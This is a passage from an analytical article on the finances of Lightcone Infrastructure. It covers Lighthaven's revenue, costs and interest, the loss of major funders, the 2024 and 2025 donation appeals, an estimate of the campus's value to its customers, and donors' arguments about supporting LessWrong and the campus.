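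| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1M | $1.8M | $2.6M | $3.2M |
| Running costs | $0.8M | $1.6M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Interest | $1M | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0.8M | $0 | $0.4M |

Revenue beat the forecast by $800,000 in 2024 and by $600,000 in 2025, but running costs exceeded their forecast by $800,000 in 2024 and by $1 million in 2025. Habryka had expected to break even in 2025 because he thought he could hold running costs at $1.6 million. Some of the 2024 spending paid for improvements to the campus rather than for keeping it open.

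The campus may also use staff time that its accounts leave out. Lightcone's 2025 budget listed its six core staff separately, at $1.4 million. Habryka guessed that about 65 percent of their work would go to LessWrong, which leaves up to $490,000 worth for the campus and everything else. If the 2025 results treat these salaries the same way, Lighthaven's real shortfall was bigger than $400,000.

*Lighthaven DC* gives the campus's 2025 operating profit as $850,000 on revenue of $3.25 million, which would mean a loss of $150,000 after interest. Lightcone's own figures imply a lower operating profit of $600,000.

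Property tax could explain the difference. Lightcone pays about $300,000 a year and has applied for an exemption, which usually takes two or three years to process. If it gets the exemption, it will also get back the tax it paid while waiting. Without the tax, Lightcone's operating profit would be about $900,000, close to the study's figure. But the study doesn't mention property tax, so this is a guess. Another passage in the study puts operating costs at $2 million, which would make the profit $1.25 million. Lightcone's accounts are probably more reliable.

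The study suggests that by 2026 Lighthaven was helping to support the rest of Lightcone. It wasn't yet doing so in 2025. In 2026 Lightcone also had to run the campus without MATS, which had moved to a space of its own. MATS had used the campus for five months and paid about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the revenue.

MATS paid less per day than almost any other customer, so Habryka expected its departure to raise revenue in the long run. He doubted that Lightcone could fill all the free dates with better-paying events during 2026, but still forecast that revenue would grow by $100,000 to $200,000. He also wrote that in many weeks of 2026, a $100,000 booking would help Lightcone as much as a $70,000 donation, since hosting one more event on an empty campus costs fairly little.

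By June 2026 Lightcone was projecting revenue of $3.5 million for the year, according to *Lighthaven DC*, though bookings for the fall were sparse. Even with that revenue, the campus would lose about $100,000 if its costs stayed at the 2025 level, and they have risen every year.

The third Inkhaven fills about a month of that fall. The first, in November 2025, cost Lightcone a net $50,000 or so, mostly because it couldn't rent the campus to other groups at the same time. Lightcone loses less rental income by hosting Inkhaven when few other groups want to book.

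### Why Lightcone depends on individual donors

Lightcone had three main funders in 2022: FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF. FTX no longer exists. Open Philanthropy mainly recommends grants for Good Ventures to make. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, will not accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone Infrastructure says this rule covers groups that do almost any "rationality community building," even if most of their work is something else. Habryka thinks the reason is concern for Moskovitz's reputation rather than doubt about Lightcone's results.

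SFF still supports Lightcone, but Tallinn is holding back half of what it recommends until he recovers his advance for the FTX settlement. A changing group of people recommends SFF's grants. About half of them have had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, because people at Lightcone are friends with many of those SFF tends to pick. Habryka very roughly estimated that Lightcone had lost the two-thirds of its 2022 funding that came from FTX and Open Philanthropy, and half of the remaining third to the settlement, leaving a sixth.

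Lightcone has few replacement funders. Habryka helps run the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, so Lightcone has never applied to it. The EA Infrastructure Fund made a grant in 2025, but its leadership was changing and Habryka didn't expect another. Newer grant programs for AI safety, run by governments and AI companies, pay for research but not for forums or buildings.

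Advertising wouldn't help much either. LessWrong gets about 20 million views a year, and at $2 per thousand views, ads would bring in about $40,000 a year. Lightcone spends more than $1 million a year on the site. In 2024 Habryka hoped that the campus would eventually make enough profit to cover some of that cost.

### The appeals

In 2023 Lightcone asked LessWrong's readers for money while it was cutting its spending by more than half. Habryka suggested $1,000 for people who used the site heavily, but much larger gifts kept Lightcone going. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the payments company Ripple, each gave $1 million that year. Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and Habryka put in about $300,000 of his own money. Lightcone also applied for funding on Manifund, where it raised $82,005 toward a goal of $1 million.

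In November 2024, Lightcone asked for $3 million in donations when it had about $200,000 in the bank. Its interest for 2024 had been due early that month, but the lender had agreed to wait until March, so Lightcone owed two payments of $1 million within a year. Habryka wrote that missing them would mean something close to bankruptcy.

Lightcone Infrastructure had raised just over $2.1 million when the appeal closed on January 19, 2025, and expected another $100,000 to $200,000. Habryka said that with less than $2 million, Lightcone would probably have had to close or make very deep cuts. Lightcone still didn't have enough for both interest payments. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 covered the late payment, so Lightcone didn't have to borrow against the building next door.

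Lightcone used about $3.1 million of donations in 2025. Nearly half of this, $1.4 million, went to Lighthaven, even though the campus came fairly close to breaking even that year. The money covered the campus's $400,000 shortfall and the $1 million of late interest. Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, puts the campus's share at around $500,000, probably because it leaves out the late payment.

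Lightcone had no late interest to pay the following year, so its December 2025 appeal set lower targets. It had less than a month's money left, needed $2 million to carry on as before, and hoped to raise $3 million. With $1.4 million, it could survive by mortgaging the building next door, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income. If it raised less than that, Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven. He would find somewhere for LessWrong's archive, but didn't think he would want to run the site on a much smaller budget.

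SFF promised to add 12.5 cents to each dollar Lightcone raised, up to $2.6 million. It would have added 25 cents if Tallinn had not been recovering his advance.

By late August 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure had raised $1,458,355 from 69 supporters through its donation page, only about $58,000 more than the amount it needed to survive. The total is probably higher, because SFF's match would add about $180,000 and donors could also give by bank transfer or through a charity in Germany. Lightcone stayed open, but it seems to have had little money to spare.

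One reader of the December appeal asked whether Lightcone would have to do this every year, or whether Anthropic's employees would soon be rich enough to pay for it. Habryka replied that he wanted no more than about 40 percent of Lightcone's money to come from people at the leading AI companies. He thought they would tend to share opinions and might all stop giving if Lightcone disagreed with them. He already regretted relying so much on Open Philanthropy. A lot of new money from Anthropic could still help indirectly if it funded other charities, whose current donors then gave to Lightcone instead. Under that limit, though, Lightcone will have to keep finding most of its donations elsewhere.

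### What is Lighthaven worth to its customers?

Habryka has tried to work out whether the campus justifies this support. In 2024, Lightcone asked many of the groups it already knew for the highest price they would pay for their event. It then estimated how much the event would add to its own costs and charged a price halfway between the two. On average, customers said they would pay twice the added cost.

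Suppose an event adds $20,000 to Lightcone's costs and the customer would pay up to $40,000 for it. The halfway price is $30,000, so the event's value to the customer is 40/30, or about 1.33 times what Lightcone earns from it. Habryka applied this ratio to the $3.1 million of event revenue he expected for 2025 and got a total value of about $4.1 million. The campus cost $3.6 million that year, so on this estimate it was worth running.

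The ratio could be too low. Customers had a reason to understate what they would pay, because they knew that a higher answer would mean a higher price. Many also said after their event that it had been worth more than they expected.

But by late 2024 Lightcone had started to bargain harder. If it now gets three-quarters of the difference instead of half, the price in the example becomes $35,000, and $3.1 million of revenue implies only about $3.5 million of value, slightly less than what the campus cost. This estimate is uncertain because Habryka wasn't sure that harder bargaining had got Lightcone a bigger share. He also assumed that all customers valued the campus as much as the groups he had asked.

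If the estimate is right, why don't the customers pay the shortfall themselves? They would have received about $1 million more in value than they paid for in 2025, so they could have covered the missing $400,000 and still come out about $600,000 ahead. A year earlier, a reader had argued that it was reasonable to charge regular customers nearly as much as they were willing to pay, since they would lose the whole benefit of the campus if Lightcone went bankrupt.

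Habryka agreed that the halfway price had been generous, but said people have a strong sense of fairness and resist giving up most of the benefit of a deal. He still expected to raise prices, because more groups wanted dates than Lighthaven could take. Raising them was probably harder in the fall of 2026, when Lighthaven had plenty of free dates.

The estimate also counts any event someone would pay for as good for the world, so an AI company's recruiting event would add to the total in the same way as a safety conference. Habryka limits his claim to donors who already think Lighthaven's customers are worth funding. For those donors the estimate may be too low, since it leaves out any benefit to guests or the public that the organizers wouldn't pay for.

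### The arguments about donating

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and reviews charities, made Lightcone his top choice in every category. He called Lighthaven by far the best event venue he had ever seen, and wanted Lightcone to pay off its loan and buy the surrounding buildings. Scott Alexander recommended the December 2025 appeal in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, praising Lightcone as both an effective charity and a pillar of the local community.

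Both know Lightcone well, but neither is neutral. Mowshowitz is on CFAR's board and has known Lightcone's staff for years, as he points out. Alexander's readers hold their Berkeley meetups at Lighthaven.

Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, felt no such personal debt to it. Rose thought LessWrong had done a lot to bring people into AI safety and help them work on it, and that many people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably see it as one of their best options for donating. But Rose had no strong view about Lightcone's other projects, including the campus, and suspected that extra money would do less for LessWrong than for most other grantees, since users write most of its content.

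Habryka says that Lightcone's former funders still think highly of its work. Rose's comments support this much more for LessWrong than for Lighthaven. Rose says that when Good Ventures withdrew, Open Philanthropy hadn't decided whether to keep funding Lightcone at all.

Some donors would rather fund only Lighthaven or only LessWrong. One, who had never visited Lighthaven, felt that Lightcone was in effect raising $2 million a year to run a web forum. This donor assumed that half of the forum's roughly 4,000 monthly users might be able to pay, and calculated a cost of about $1,000 for each of them. Habryka replied that his chart had been misleading and that about 10,000 people logged in each month. The same method then gives about $400 per person, and it leaves out most readers, who never log in. The donor still thought LessWrong was quite possibly the best forum on the internet and gave $200.

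Another supporter would happily recommend Lighthaven but wasn't sure that LessWrong did any good. They thought LessWrong drew writers away from their own blogs and that its voting system, which gives some users' votes more weight, encouraged groupthink. They wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organizations.

When a reader asked about separate donations, Habryka said there was no real way to arrange them. The same staff work on everything, and $2 million of the $3 million Lightcone needed for 2025 was interest. Dismissing its specialist programmers and a third of its core team would cut Lightcone's spending by only about 20 percent. Lightcone expects to close both LessWrong and the campus if it runs out of money, so a donor who cares only about LessWrong has to help pay for the campus too.

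Lightcone's salaries have also drawn complaints. In 2024 a pseudonymous reader divided the $1.4 million staff budget by six, got about $230,000 per person, and asked whether Lightcone had considered cutting pay in half. Habryka replied that salaries had already been about half their usual level for six to eight months, and that he was taking nothing himself. The $230,000 also included payroll taxes, insurance, food and office space, so average pay was about 25 percent lower.

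Lightcone normally aims to pay 70 percent of what its staff could earn in industry. Habryka expected to lose people if he kept pay at half that level. The $1.4 million budget apparently assumed that salaries would return to normal, so the reader had a point. Keeping the cuts for another year might have saved up to $700,000, though that would still have been less than one interest payment.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 in 2024 because he had benefited from LessWrong and thought it right to contribute. But he guessed that once Lightcone had the $3 million it needed, further donations would probably do more good elsewhere.

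A donor who had given $100,000 that year decided not to give again in 2025. The donor thought LessWrong was great and that the world would be extremely stupid to let Lighthaven close, but wasn't enthusiastic about most conferences or about Lightcone's campaigns to influence the public. Lightcone makes other people more effective, but there were few people the donor wanted to make more effective. The donor would have preferred someone else to take over Lighthaven, one or two people to maintain LessWrong, and the rest of the team to do research or build something new.
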